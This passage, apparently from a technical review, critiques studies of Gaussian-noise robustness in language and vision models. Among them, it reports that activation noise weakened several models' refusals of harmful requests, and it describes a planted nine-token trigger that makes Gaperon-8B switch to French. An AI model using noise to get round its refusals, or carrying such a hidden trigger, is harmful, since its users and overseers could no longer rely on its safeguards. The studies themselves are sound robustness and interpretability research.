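If two models have the same clean score, a researcher can compare their robustness without fitting a trend, because lost points, relative loss and chance-corrected loss all rank them in the same order. This comparison works best when the researcher trains both models and changes only one thing between them, as Agarwal and colleagues did in the most detailed embedding-noise experiment of this type.

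They wanted to know whether an extra term in the training loss makes a model more robust. The term comes from a mathematical analysis of attention. Take the embedding xₜ of one token and subtract an attention-weighted average of the embeddings before it. The weights in this average depend on xₜ itself, because attention uses the current token to decide which earlier ones matter. If embeddings had a single coordinate, a small change in xₜ would change the difference by

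mₜ = 1 − a × Varₜ

times as much. Here Varₜ is the attention-weighted variance of the earlier embeddings and a measures how strongly the current token influences the weights. At mₜ = 0, a small change in xₜ leaves the difference unchanged, so xₜ can no longer be recovered from it. Agarwal and colleagues call mₜ the margin and add a penalty of −ln|mₜ|, which grows without limit as the margin approaches zero.

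For example, let a = 0.25 and suppose that attention gives equal weight to two earlier values. If they are 0 and 2, their variance is 1, the margin is 0.75 and the penalty is 0.29. If they are 0 and 3.9, the variance is 3.8, the margin is about 0.05 and the penalty is 3.0. For real embeddings, a becomes a matrix A, the variance becomes a covariance matrix Σₜ, and the full training loss is

loss = cross-entropy − λ × Σ ln|det(I − ΣₜA)|

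where the sum runs over the tokens and λ sets the strength of the penalty. A separate attention layer that reads the embeddings computes the penalty. The 12 layers that make the predictions keep their usual design, so the penalty can affect those layers only through the embeddings and the training that follows from them.

Agarwal and colleagues trained their 27.5-million-parameter models on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia text, and SimpleBooks-92, a collection of books in simple English. They mainly compared ordinary training (λ = 0) with λ = 0.05. The two models started from the same random seed and trained for 20 passes through the data with the same optimizer settings.

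The matching gave the models nearly the same final clean perplexity. On WikiText-103 it was 15.53 without the penalty and 15.57 with it, and on SimpleBooks-92 it was 10.73 without and 10.71 with. The table gives the median degradation ratios under noise on the embeddings, along with the typical (root-mean-square) length of the noise on one token.

| Noise | Typical length | WikiText, ordinary | WikiText, penalty | SimpleBooks, ordinary | SimpleBooks, penalty |
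|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, σ = 0.05 | 1.0 | 51.10 | 55.75 | 33.41 | 32.82 |
| Independent, σ = 0.10 | 2.0 | 311.32 | 116.99 | 212.11 | 75.98 |
| Independent, σ = 0.15 | 2.9 | 525.27 | 180.72 | 338.38 | 90.81 |
| Independent, σ = 0.20 | 3.9 | 681.58 | 269.18 | 391.16 | 108.22 |
| Independent, σ = 0.25 | 4.9 | 775.81 | 364.92 | 413.45 | 130.91 |
| Shared direction, σ = 1.5 | 1.5 | 59.48 | 50.88 | 41.05 | 23.25 |
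| Shared direction, σ = 3.0 | 3.0 | 201.56 | 135.75 | 127.55 | 56.74 |
| Shared direction, σ = 4.5 | 4.5 | 329.51 | 207.99 | 202.22 | 83.00 |
| Shared direction, σ = 6.0 | 6.0 | 419.11 | 273.24 | 250.71 | 107.96 |

At the strongest independent noise, the penalty cut the degradation ratio by more than half on WikiText-103 and by more than two-thirds on SimpleBooks-92. It also helped at every level of shared-direction noise, which Agarwal and colleagues call drift. The clean perplexities were nearly equal, so a difference in clean performance can't explain these gains.

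### How much the experiment shows

The headline comparison, at σ = 0.25, is between two models that no longer work. On WikiText-103, the ordinary model has a perplexity of about 12,000 at that noise level, which is worse than guessing uniformly over its vocabulary. It is already about level with uniform guessing at σ = 0.15. The model with the penalty has a perplexity of roughly 5,700 at σ = 0.25, which is better than uniform guessing but still useless in practice. A predictor that ignored the context and gave each token its overall frequency in the corpus would also beat uniform guessing, possibly by a lot.

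The weaker noise levels are therefore more informative, and the gain disappears at the weakest, σ = 0.05. At that level, the penalized model was slightly worse on WikiText-103, with a ratio of 55.75 against 51.10 without the penalty, and practically equal on SimpleBooks-92. Perplexity had still risen more than thirtyfold. The experiment has no results for noise mild enough to only double or triple perplexity, where the model could still be of some use, so it doesn't show whether the penalty helps there.

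The case is stronger at σ = 0.10. The implied perplexity on WikiText-103 is about 4,900 for the ordinary model and 1,800 for the penalized one. On SimpleBooks-92, the figures are about 2,300 and 800 respectively. All four are better than a uniform guess, and the two models' 95% ranges across samples of text are far apart. Shared-direction noise at σ = 1.5 also favoured the penalty on SimpleBooks-92, where the ratio was 23 with the penalty and 41 without it, but on WikiText-103 the ranges overlapped heavily.

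The ratios support Agarwal and colleagues' description of the advantage under independent noise as widening steadily with σ, but ratios of this size exaggerate differences at the high end. In added loss per token, the WikiText-103 gap is 0.98 at σ = 0.10, peaks at 1.07 at σ = 0.15 and shrinks to 0.75 at σ = 0.25. At σ = 0.25, the ordinary model's loss has risen by 6.65 and the penalized model's by 5.90, which is 11% less.

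#### Longer embeddings

The paper doesn't report the embeddings' norms, so we don't know how large the noise is relative to them. The penalty may have helped only by increasing those norms.

One reason to suspect this is that Agarwal and colleagues describe A as a learnable matrix and mention no constraint on its sign. In the one-coordinate case, a negative a turns the margin into 1 + |a| × Varₜ, which can never reach zero. The penalty −ln|mₜ| is then negative and keeps falling as the variance rises. With a = −0.25, it is −0.22 for earlier values of 0 and 2, and −3.26 for values of 0 and 20. They note that negative coupling favours widely spread embeddings. The full theory also has a squared-error term that would hold embeddings close to their context, but they left it out of training because they considered weight decay and early stopping sufficient.

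Another result from Agarwal and colleagues fits this reading. They scored each position by its penalty, bₜ = −ln|det(I − ΣₜA)|, and weighted it in proportion to exp(bₜ). After training on WikiText-103, five positions held 95.7% of the weight, compared with 11.8% when A was random. They interpret these positions as "support tokens", the few places where the model is closest to instability. But the first two tokens of any text always score exactly 0, because the first has no tokens before it and the second has only one, which makes the covariance zero for both. If training pushed the scores of later positions well below zero, almost all the weight would fall on the first few tokens of every text, whatever they were. The locations of the high-weight positions would show whether this happened, but the paper doesn't report them.

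The published ratios allow a partial test of the length explanation. If the penalty had only made every embedding c times as long, the penalized model at noise scale σ would behave like the ordinary model at σ/c, with the same c at every σ. Interpolating between the WikiText-103 results gives a c of about 1 at σ = 0.05, 1.4 at 0.10, 1.8 at 0.15 and 2.2 at 0.25. On SimpleBooks-92, c rises from 1 to about 3. A uniform change in length therefore can't explain the whole pattern. Possible explanations include an uneven change, such as longer embeddings for only some tokens, and a real improvement in how the layers handle large disturbances.

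#### Independent and shared-direction noise

Any comparison of the two forms of noise should also account for their length. At a typical length of about 3, independent noise multiplied the ordinary model's perplexity on WikiText-103 by 525, and shared-direction noise multiplied it by 202. At the top of their ranges, shared-direction noise was longer than independent noise (6.0 against 4.9) but still increased perplexity less.

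It is too early to conclude that the model copes well with coherent shifts, because shared-direction noise leaves some tokens almost clean. Its length depends on a single random number per token, whereas independent noise has nearly the same length on every token. Under shared-direction noise, half the tokens receive less than about two-thirds of the typical length, and 8% receive less than a tenth. The noise also leaves 383 of the 384 directions unchanged.

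#### One training run per setting

The ranges that Agarwal and colleagues report reflect variation between samples of validation text but not between training runs. Their comparison of penalty strengths gives some indirect evidence about the variation between runs. They trained one model for each value of λ and tested all of them at σ = 0.25:

| λ | WikiText-103 | SimpleBooks-92 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 775.81 | 413.45 |
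| 0.02 | 328.51 | 127.30 |
| 0.05 | 364.92 | 130.91 |
| 0.10 | 381.28 | 138.09 |
| 0.25 | 393.06 | 139.22 |

On each corpus, the four penalized models are close together and far from the ordinary one, so the gap is unlikely to come from a lucky run with the penalty. It could still come from an unlucky run of the ordinary model, because there is only one such model per corpus and all the models share a seed. Bad luck is less plausible, though, because the same gap appeared on both corpora.

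The weakest penalty in the table had the largest effect, and increasing it twelvefold made things slightly worse. If the model were robust because it was kept away from the point of instability, as proposed, a stronger penalty might be expected to help more, at least at first. Agarwal and colleagues take the result to mean that a small safety margin is enough, but it is equally consistent with almost any pressure on the embeddings producing the gain.

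These explanations could be distinguished by training a third model as a control, with an ordinary penalty or bonus on embedding length tuned so that its embeddings end up as long as those of the penalized model. If it proved equally robust, the margin would be irrelevant to robustness. Even with several seeds for each model, and relative noise starting low enough that perplexity rises by only a few per cent, the experiment would be small because each model has fewer than 30 million parameters.

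## What noise tests have found in existing models

Researchers have added Gaussian noise to existing models in four places: the token embeddings, the activations inside the layers, the single vector a model produces for a whole text, and the pixels of an image. The same σ means something different in each place, so these results can't be combined into one ranking. The studies are also small, and most used noise for purposes other than comparing models' robustness.

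### Embedding noise

*Proof-of-Machine-Learning-Inference* sought noise that leaves GPT-2's output intact. The noise's standard deviation, σ, ranged from 0.05 to 0.4 times the scale of the embeddings, so the strongest noise was probably about 40% as long as a typical embedding and turned it by about 22°. But perplexity on a sample of Wikipedia text rose by at most 1.31%.

Accuracy on three multiple-choice tests fell by at most 0.67 percentage points, but this is weaker evidence. On HellaSwag, where the model picks one of four endings for a passage, GPT-2 scored 25% without noise, the same as guessing, so it had no above-chance accuracy to lose. On PIQA, a two-option test of physical common sense, GPT-2 scored 62%, but with only 100 questions the standard error is nearly 5 points.

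The perplexity result fits Meng and colleagues' finding that noise about as long as the embeddings did little damage in the larger GPT-2 XL, although they perturbed only the subject of each sentence. In the small GPT that Agarwal and colleagues trained, perplexity rose more than a hundredfold at σ = 0.25. We don't know how long that model's embeddings were, so we can't tell whether it was more fragile than GPT-2 or received stronger noise relative to its embeddings.

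GPT-2 dates from 2019, and no one appears to have published a sweep of embedding noise on a large open model from 2026. LawZero's experiments included recent models but used activation noise. Anyone with enough computing power could run an embedding-noise sweep, because the weights are free to download.

### Mathematical reasoning under activation noise

In the preprint *Noise Injection Systemically Degrades Large Language Model Safety Guardrails*, Shahani and Scheutz (2025) tested whether a model can still reason through competition mathematics with noise added to its activations. They used an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that DeepSeek had trained to imitate the step-by-step reasoning of its much larger R1 model. The questions were the 15 problems in the first part of AIME 2025, an American competition for strong secondary-school students.

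They added noise with the same σ to the activations entering every layer, and drew new noise each time the model ran. The noise therefore affected both the tokens the model read and those it wrote. The model could write up to 16,384 tokens per problem. They graded the answers by hand. The table gives their averages over five runs. The last column, calculated from the others, is the share of finished answers that were correct.

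| σ | Correct | Arithmetic errors | Unfinished | Correct among finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 | 1.0 | 10.0 | 80% |
| 0.004 | 3.2 | 3.0 | 8.8 | 52% |
| 0.005 | 4.2 | 2.4 | 8.4 | 64% |
| 0.006 | 3.8 | 2.0 | 9.2 | 66% |
| 0.007 | 1.8 | 2.8 | 10.4 | 39% |
| 0.008 | 0.8 | 2.4 | 11.8 | 25% |
| 0.009 | 1.4 | 1.0 | 12.6 | 58% |

The number of correct answers stayed near 4 up to σ = 0.006 and then fell by more than half. Shahani and Scheutz conclude that the noise leaves reasoning largely intact. In most of the noisy answers they read, the model still set up the right equations and ordered the steps sensibly, and its mistakes were mainly in arithmetic or substitution.

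This conclusion is doubtful because the model left 10 of the 15 problems unfinished even without noise. It often kept rechecking its work until it ran out of tokens. Weak noise seems to have broken some of these loops, so the model finished more answers, but a smaller share of them were right. These two effects roughly cancelled out at σ = 0.005, so the model looked unaffected when it wasn't. A higher token limit might have raised the noise-free score and made the decline visible at weaker noise.

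With so few problems, chance also has a large effect on the scores. Shahani and Scheutz published the individual runs for a variant in which the prompt included a partly wrong attempt at each solution. At σ = 0.008, the five runs solved 1, 4, 0, 1 and 1 problems. All five runs without noise solved 3, probably because nothing in them was random, so they amount to one observation. The difference between 4 and 4.2 in the main experiment is therefore too small to distinguish from chance. The decline at stronger noise is more believable because it also appeared in the variant, where the average fell from 3 without noise to 0.6 at σ = 0.009.

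The variant checked another impression from the main experiment, that noise made the model better at catching its own mistakes. The model corrected the planted errors about 83% of the time, both without noise and with weak noise. The noisy model had probably seemed more careful only because it made more mistakes to correct.

Long solutions may be especially sensitive to noise because each token is another chance for an error. If noise caused one error per 5,000 tokens on average, about 63% of 5,000-token solutions would contain at least one, which the model would have to notice and correct. LawZero found that Llama3.1-8B, which has the same architecture, could still answer easy comprehension questions at σ = 0.010, although that noise entered at different points in each layer. Noise can apparently prevent a model from finishing a long calculation while leaving it able to understand a sentence.

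Strong noise can also stop a model from writing sensible text. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) used Gaussian noise to corrupt a model's processing. The expected output was ordinary English, but in 6 of 10 test cases the model sometimes produced repeated characters, fragments of code or HTML tags. The paper's conclusions held when the main measurements were repeated with neutral words in place of the noise. Shahani and Scheutz avoided the problem by restricting σ to values at which the text stayed readable. However, they chose those values from a single trial run at each setting, so their table covers only the range in which they already expected a gradual decline.

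#### More training on arithmetic

Shahani and Scheutz also tested whether a skill becomes more resistant to noise when a model is trained on it for longer. They fine-tuned Gemma 2B, a small model from Google, on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic word problems. Each training set had 7,000 examples, made up of 70, 700 or 7,000 different problems repeated as needed, so that every pass through the data involved the same amount of training. They also varied the number of passes between 1 and 10, which gave nine models, and tested each model eight times at every noise level.

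Under strong noise, all the models scored similarly. After a single pass, the model trained on 7,000 different problems scored higher than those trained on fewer, but its score declined in much the same way. Shahani and Scheutz take this to mean that fine-tuning makes shallow changes, which noise disrupts without removing the knowledge from pretraining.

That is possible, but the scores would also converge if the noise were simply too strong for any of the models to do arithmetic. For example, two models that score 40% and 20% on clean inputs would converge if noise reduced both to 5%, regardless of the depth of their training. Comparing the models at intermediate noise would be more useful, because a researcher could check whether extra training preserved a larger share of the clean score.

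The scoring also adds some uncertainty. The models often ignored the requested answer format, so a program took the last number in each response as the answer. If a response broke off after "Step 2/2", the program recorded an answer of 2. Shahani and Scheutz believe such stray numbers would rarely match the correct answer, because few correct answers have one digit. Their argument doesn't cover the opposite error, in which a response reaches the right answer but is marked wrong because it continues to another number. Noise could make that error more common.

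#### Model size

Shahani and Scheutz found that adding noise to activations made most of the models they tested less reliable at refusing harmful requests. They found no consistent relation between model size and resilience. The 7-billion-parameter Gemma was less resilient than the 2-billion-parameter one, but the newer 27-billion-parameter Gemma-2 was much more resilient than either.

This comparison uses absolute σ, so some or all of Gemma-2 27B's advantage may come from the size of its vectors. The models also differ in age and training. The experiment therefore gives no reason to expect larger models to be more robust, but it can't rule out an effect of model size.

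### Classifiers that read a model's vectors

Sahoo and colleagues tested what happens when a company updates its language model but keeps an old classifier that takes the model's vectors as input. They used two Qwen models to turn online comments into vectors, taking the activation at the last token, and the classifier labeled each comment as toxic or not.

The classifier was a logistic regression, which computes a weighted sum of the coordinates of each comment's vector z and converts it to a probability. The researchers trained it on 7,000 comments and tested it on 2,000, half of them toxic. To imitate an update, they rescaled each vector to length 1, disturbed it in one of three ways, and rescaled it to length 1 again so that only its direction changed.

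| Drift | Vector before the second rescaling | Turn at σ = 0.02 | Turn at σ = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | z + ε, with new noise ε for each comment | 31° | 77° |
| Directional | z + σv, with the same unit vector v for all comments | 1.1° | 8.5° |
| Rotational | cos θ · z + sin θ · Qz, with θ = σ × 90° | 1.8° | 13.5° |

Q is a random rotation or reflection, the same for every comment. The angles in the table follow from the formulas, using the 896 dimensions that Sahoo and colleagues give for the smaller model. The relative noise is about 30σ for Gaussian drift and σ for directional drift.

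Sahoo and colleagues measured performance with the ROC-AUC, the probability that the classifier scores a random toxic comment higher than a random harmless one. Guessing gives 50%. The classifier's ROC-AUC started at 85% to 90%, fell by less than 5% below σ = 0.01, and was close to 50% above σ = 0.02. At σ = 0.028, it was 49.75%. At the largest σ, it was between about 46% and 52% for all three kinds of drift.

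The paper describes this as a collapse after a drift of 1% to 2%, but for Gaussian drift, the relative noise is 30% to 60% at σ = 0.01 to 0.02 and 84% at σ = 0.028. Failing when the noise is nearly as long as the input is much less alarming than failing after a turn of 1°.

The size of the collapse is still hard to explain. By the paper's estimate, a typical comment has a score of about 1 or −1, and Gaussian noise at σ = 0.02 adds an error with a standard deviation of about 0.6. Such an error would reverse only about 5% of the decisions. One possible explanation is that the classifier first divides each coordinate by its standard deviation across comments. If a few large coordinates account for most of a vector's length, the others vary little, and dividing by their standard deviations greatly magnifies the noise.

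The directional result is even harder to reconcile with the formula. Adding the same vector to every comment adds the same amount to every score. This can push all the comments over the decision threshold and ruin accuracy, but it doesn't change their order, and ROC-AUC depends only on order. The second rescaling should change the order only slightly, so a fall to 50% suggests that the experiment differed from its written description. Confirming this would require checking the code.

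#### Confident errors

Under drift, the classifier's accuracy fell to 51.7%, but its average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73. It made 72% of its wrong decisions with a confidence above 0.8. A company that monitored only average confidence might miss the failure, and checking accuracy would require new comments with correct labels.

Logistic regression makes this kind of failure likely. It converts a score s to a probability with 1/(1 + e^(−s)), so a score of 2 means 88% confidence that the comment is toxic, and a score of −2 means 88% confidence that it is harmless. Noise that moves a score from 2 to −2 can therefore change the label while leaving the confidence at 88%. The classifier cannot detect unusual inputs, so a large score caused by noise produces the same confidence as any other score of that size.

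Sahoo and colleagues' exact confidence figures are uncertain because some of them conflict. They state that 38.4% of all test comments received a confident wrong label, but if 48.3% of labels were wrong and 72% of those were confident, the share is only 35%. Their calibration error at the greatest drift, the gap between confidence and accuracy, is 22.6% in the text and 26.9% in a plot. The main finding doesn't depend on which of these figures is right.

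The classifier also did slightly worse with the instruction-tuned model than with the base model. Its ROC-AUC fell by 41.2% with the tuned model and 39.2% with the base model, and the tuned model separated toxic and harmless comments less clearly even before the drift. The paper attributes the difference to instruction tuning, but the tuned model had 4 billion parameters and the base model 0.6 billion, so size could equally explain it. A fair comparison would use the base and tuned versions of the same model.

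These results apply only to a simple classifier, because the noise never passed through the language model's layers. It's also unclear how closely random drift resembles the drift from a real model update, and Sahoo and colleagues list the typical size of real drift as an open question. They could measure it by running the same comments through two successive versions of a model.

### Medical images with pixel noise

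Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Adaptation Gym*, studied whether a model becomes less confident as its input gets worse. They fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, which reads both images and text, to answer yes-or-no questions about medical scans, such as whether a picture shows the liver. They added Gaussian noise to the pixels of the test images, repeatedly doubling its standard deviation (σ) from 1 to 128 on a brightness scale of 0 to 255. They trained each version of the model with four random seeds and evaluated each seed ten times.

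At σ = 128, noise can brighten the dark parts of an image as well as make it grainy. If a program clips brightness values below 0 to 0, noise can only brighten a black pixel, raising its average brightness to about 50. Scans often have large black areas, so strong noise would also reduce their contrast.

Samplawski and colleagues compared ordinary fine-tuning with several methods meant to make a model's confidence more realistic. Most are Bayesian, meaning they treat the fine-tuned weights as uncertain and average the predictions over many plausible values. Temperature scaling, a much simpler method, divides all the model's raw scores by one number chosen on separate validation data. This changes the probabilities but never the top answer. The table gives results for five of the methods on clean images, along with their uncertainty at σ = 128.

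| Method | Clean accuracy | Clean loss | Uncertainty on wrong answers at σ = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 89.2% | 0.980 | Low |
| Temperature scaling | 89.2% | 0.270 | Competitive with the Bayesian methods |
| Laplace (Bayesian) | 89.1% | 0.320 | High |
| BLoB (Bayesian) | 88.6% | 0.276 | High |
| ScalaBL (Bayesian) | 87.7% | 0.265 | High |

The accuracies are too close to separate the methods, since the test has only 358 questions and each score has a standard error of about 1.7 points. But the losses differ greatly. Ordinary fine-tuning answered 89% of the questions correctly, yet its average loss was 0.98, worse than the 0.69 of a model that always gave "yes" and "no" equal probability. For the loss to be that high with only 11% of answers wrong, the model must have been extremely confident in many of those wrong answers.

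As the noise increased, accuracy fell sharply and loss rose for every method. Samplawski and colleagues measured uncertainty by the entropy of the model's answer, −Σ p ln p, which for two options is 0 when the model is certain and 0.69 when it is evenly split. At σ = 128, models with ordinary fine-tuning had low entropy even on questions they got wrong. The Bayesian models in the table had much higher entropy. Gemma 3, a model from Google, showed a similar pattern.

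Two models with the same accuracy on noisy scans can fail in different ways. Suppose both answer 60% of the questions correctly, but one always reports 99% confidence and the other 60%. Their losses are about 1.85 and 0.67. If a hospital sends every answer below 90% confidence to a radiologist, the radiologist reviews all of the second model's answers and none of the first's. The hospital can therefore tell that the second model has become useless for automatic diagnosis, but it can't use confidence to separate the first model's wrong diagnoses from its correct ones.

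High entropy on wrong answers is only useful if the model is more certain when it's right. A model that reported 60% confidence on every scan, clean or noisy, would look cautious under noise but would send every patient to the radiologist. The main comparison at σ = 128 plots entropy only for wrong answers, so it can't rule out such a model. A better check would count the errors among a model's high-confidence answers and the correct answers it withholds.

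### Closed models

Outsiders can't run most of these tests on closed models that companies offer only as online services. Users can send text and often images, but they can't access the embeddings or the layers. They also can't measure the lengths of the model's vectors, so they couldn't convert a company's published σ to relative noise.

Outsiders can still run some related tests. They can upload noisy images, though the service may shrink or smooth them before they reach the model. They can also misspell or delete words, as Tao and colleagues did with open models, and count how often the answers change. Some companies sell vectors that summarize whole texts, and a customer could add noise to these before passing them to a classifier. That would be the same kind of test as Sahoo and colleagues' and would measure the customer's classifier, not the company's model.

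Researchers testing an online model have to repeat both the clean and the noisy questions, mixed together over the same period. Otherwise they could mistake other changes in the answers for an effect of noise, because the model may answer the same clean question differently and the company may update it during the experiment.

Researchers can also estimate a closed model's confidence by asking it the same question many times or asking how sure it is. Samplawski and colleagues point out that these methods measure only the uncertainty in a model's outputs, not in its parameters. The methods also can't show whether a small disturbance grows or shrinks as it passes through the layers.

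The direct evidence on embedding and activation noise therefore comes from open models, many of them small. A company could add to this evidence without releasing weights by running its own noise sweep and publishing the clean perplexity, the degradation ratios and the relative noise at each step.

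## Whether noise tests predict behaviour on unfamiliar text

Someone choosing a model to summarize hospital notes wants to know how well it handles abbreviations and phrasing that were rare in its training data. Users don't enter noisy embeddings, so a Gaussian noise test helps with this choice only if models that tolerate noise also tend to do well on unfamiliar text. There is a sensible argument that they should, but there is no direct evidence and the indirect evidence is mixed.

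### The argument from smoothness

An unfamiliar sentence may have vectors close to those of a sentence the model handles well. If the model's output changes slowly in that region, the model will give similar outputs for both, but if the output changes quickly, even a small difference between the sentences may lead to a wrong answer. A noise test measures how quickly the output changes around known inputs, so a model that is unstable there may also fail on new inputs nearby.

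Ng, Cho and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting Out-of-Domain Generalization with Local Manifold Smoothness*, found support for a version of this argument, though they reworded text instead of adding Gaussian noise. They made ten altered copies of each test example, for instance by translating it into another language and back. They measured a classifier's stability as the share of copies it put in the class it chose most often. A classifier that gave four stars to seven of the ten copies of a product review scored 0.7, whether or not four stars was correct. Across 3,222 text and image models, the more stable ones tended to be more accurate on domains absent from training, such as reviews of other kinds of product.

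This only partly supports Gaussian noise tests. Ng and colleagues measured stability on unfamiliar examples, whereas a noise test normally uses familiar text. They also compared stability with accuracy rather than effective robustness, which excludes the part of that accuracy predicted by clean accuracy. To get models that differed enough, they trained many with some labels replaced at random. Wrong labels probably make a classifier both less stable and less accurate everywhere, and that alone would produce a correlation.

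*False Fixed Points* (2025) tested the related idea that Gaussian noise on embeddings moves a model's final activations more when its answer is wrong than when it is right. It compared confident wrong answers with confident correct ones at eight noise scales (σ) from 0.0025 to 0.05. The difference in sensitivity was small and did not grow steadily with σ. In two smaller models, TinyLlama-1B-Chat and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, sensitivity was slightly lower for wrong answers, but within 2–3% of that for correct ones. The results show that a model's confident wrong answers can be about as stable under noise as its confident correct ones. Because each comparison is between answers from the same model, they don't rule out a link between sensitivity and error across models.

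Smoothness also can't help when the right answer for similar wording changes between domains. "Unpredictable" is usually praise in a film review but a serious complaint in a review of a car's steering. A classifier trained on film reviews that treats the two uses alike is stable, but it gets the car review wrong.

### Real text uses real tokens

The main objection to the smoothness argument is that random noise and unfamiliar text change different things. The model looks up the embeddings for any text, however strange, in the same table. A hospital note may share most of its tokens with a film review but combine them in ways that are new to the model. Embedding noise keeps a familiar sequence but replaces each vector with one that the model has never received.

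Noise could push one token's embedding towards another's, but very little of the noise points towards any one token. With 4,096 coordinates, a noise vector is about 64σ long, but its component in the direction of any particular other token is typically only about σ. Even among 100,000 other tokens, if their directions are unrelated, the largest such component is about 4.4σ, or 7% of the noise's length.

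A model can be much more sensitive to changes in some directions than in others, and a noise test can fail to reveal this. Suppose that model A's output changes by 10 for a step of length 1 along any of 20 directions, and by 0.1 along each of the other 4,076. Model B's output changes by 0.7 in every direction. A random step of length 1 changes A's output by about 0.71 and B's by 0.70, so a noise test can't distinguish them. But if unfamiliar text moves the input vectors along A's 20 sensitive directions, A's output changes about 14 times as much as B's.

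Real text quite likely does vary more in the directions to which a model is sensitive, because training rewards the model for responding to differences between real sentences. Hua, Li and colleagues (2022) expected ordinary Gaussian noise to push an example outside the region where real data lie, so in *Improving Pre-trained Language Model Fine-tuning with Noise Stability Regularization* they designed noise that points only in directions in which similar examples vary. They take the differences between an example's vector and those of its nearest neighbours, make these differences perpendicular to one another, and add them up with random Gaussian weights.

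Hua and colleagues used both kinds of noise in fine-tuning, with an extra loss term for each later layer:

penalty = λ × ‖f(x) − f(x + ε)‖²

Here f(x) is the layer's output for a clean example x, ε is the noise and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Models trained this way did better on unseen question-answering domains, and noise built from neighbours worked better than ordinary Gaussian noise on most of them.

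This is the closest thing to positive evidence for Gaussian noise tests in language models, because making a model more stable under noise also made it better on new text. However, the penalty also discourages overfitting, and that alone could improve performance on new domains. Even if stability was the cause, a noise test might rank models badly when they differ in architecture or training data. In a separate experiment, Hua and colleagues fine-tuned versions of RoBERTa-Large to recognize paraphrases and compared them. With noise at 5% of the input's magnitude, the versions whose activations changed less tended to be more accurate, but the researchers measured accuracy on the same kind of sentence pairs as in training.

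### What noise does to attention heads

Embeddings come from a fixed table, so nobody can type text that produces noisy ones. But activations vary continuously, and an unfamiliar combination of tokens may well produce activations that the model never computed in training. If embedding noise disturbed the later layers in the same way as unfamiliar words do, the objection wouldn't matter much.

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared the effects of changing a word and adding Gaussian noise inside GPT-2 small. They used prompts like "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", which the model should complete with "Mary". In one version, they changed the second "John" to "Mary", which made "John" the right answer. In the other, they kept the words the same and added noise to the embedding of the second "John", with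 a standard deviation three times that of the embeddings.

Earlier researchers had worked out which attention heads GPT-2 small uses for this task. A head is one of several parts of an attention layer. It gives each token so far a weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and copies information from the tokens with the largest weights. Three kinds of head matter here:

- Duplicate-token heads notice that "John" has appeared twice.
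- S-inhibition heads use this to steer later heads away from the repeated name.
- Name-mover heads attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output.

On 500 clean prompts, the name movers gave the correct name an average weight of 0.58. After the word swap, they kept the same pattern with the names reversed. Under noise, they gave "Mary" 0.26 and "John" 0.21. Zhang and Nanda take this as a sign that noise removes the information and also disrupts the mechanism.

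The split in attention is weak evidence on its own. If someone smudged the second name on a printed page, a careful reader wouldn't know who gave the book to whom and would have to consider both names, so an intact mechanism could also divide its attention between them. A useful control would be to replace the second "John" with a third name, such as "Carol", and see whether attention splits the same way.

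Their restoration test is more convincing. They reran the altered prompts with the S-inhibition heads reset to their values on the clean prompt, which gives the name movers back the information about which name to avoid. They measured recovery by the gap between the two names' scores, scaled so that 0 is the altered run and 1 is the clean one. Recovery was 1.04 after the word swap but only 0.49 under noise, so the noise did further damage that the loss of that information doesn't explain.

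One of the duplicate-token heads, in the model's first layer, normally helps with the task. Under noise, however, restoring its clean output made the model's predictions worse on two of the three measures that Zhang and Nanda focused on and slightly worse on the third. This did not happen with the word swap. The head receives the noisy embedding directly, before any other layer can reduce the noise, and it had largely stopped attending from the second "John" to the first.

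Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative. It concerns one small model and one task, and the noise vectors were about three times as long as the embeddings. Weaker noise might leave the heads working normally. They also compared noise with word swaps on factual prompts in GPT-2 XL, restoring groups of layers to see which helped the model recall a fact. The largest effect was two to five times as high with noise as with word swaps. For some arithmetic tasks in GPT-J, however, word swaps gave the more concentrated result.

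### Noise compared with neutral words

*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (May 2026) allows a similar comparison in a larger and more recent model, Gaperon-8B. The model switches from English to French when its input contains a certain sequence of nine Latin tokens, which its developers planted in its training data. To find out how the switch works, the researchers replaced the embeddings of those tokens with Gaussian noise. The noise sometimes garbled the model's output, so they repeated the main measurements with the embeddings of randomly chosen common words, such as "the" and "of".

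For each layer tested, they reset the activation at the last token to its clean value and measured how much of the preference for French came back. At layers 7, 15 and 31, the results with noise and with neutral words agreed to within about 3 percentage points. At layer 3, the reset recovered 1% of the preference with noise and 47% with neutral words.

The researchers explain the gap by noting that the model combines the nine tokens into a single signal across layers 3 to 7, so after layer 3 it still has to read from the positions of the Latin tokens. Neutral words leave vectors there that the heads can use, but noise does not. Their overall account of the mechanism still held after the change, including the layers where the signal forms and the last layer's large role in turning it into French.

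The early-layer result is the troubling one for a robustness test. A researcher tracing a mechanism can check whether the same layers stand out under both methods, but a robustness score measures the amount of damage, and embedding noise passes through every early layer before reaching the output. Part of the measured damage may therefore come from a breakdown that real words, even irrelevant ones, would not cause. The size of that part in an ordinary noise test is unknown, because the noise here replaced the embeddings entirely, while an ordinary test adds noise to them and preserves some of the original.

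### Typing errors and missing words

Some unfamiliar text is damaged text, with typing errors, scanning errors or missing words. Researchers can measure how models respond to this damage directly. Tao and colleagues tested 18 decoder models, which write text from left to right, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. They found that the models differed more in their response to wrong characters than to missing words.

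The coefficient of variation measures how much the models differ from one another, not how much damage the noise does. If every model lost exactly half its agreement, the coefficient would be 0. It was calculated at each corruption rate by dividing the standard deviation of the models' retained agreement by its mean, then averaged over the rates. The average was 2.0% when words were missing and 4.8% when characters were wrong.

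Tao and colleagues reached the same conclusion with a second measure, the share of variation in the response to each sentence that depends on which model reads it. This share was 0.7% for missing words and 4.6% for wrong characters. Keyboard slips, scanning errors and swapped neighbouring letters separated the models about as much as random characters did.

The low figure for missing words suggests that a noise test would be of little use in predicting how models differ when words are missing. If all the models respond almost identically, there is hardly any difference to predict. Two models could differ greatly in their tolerance for Gaussian noise and still be affected about equally by missing words.

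#### How a typing error changes the input

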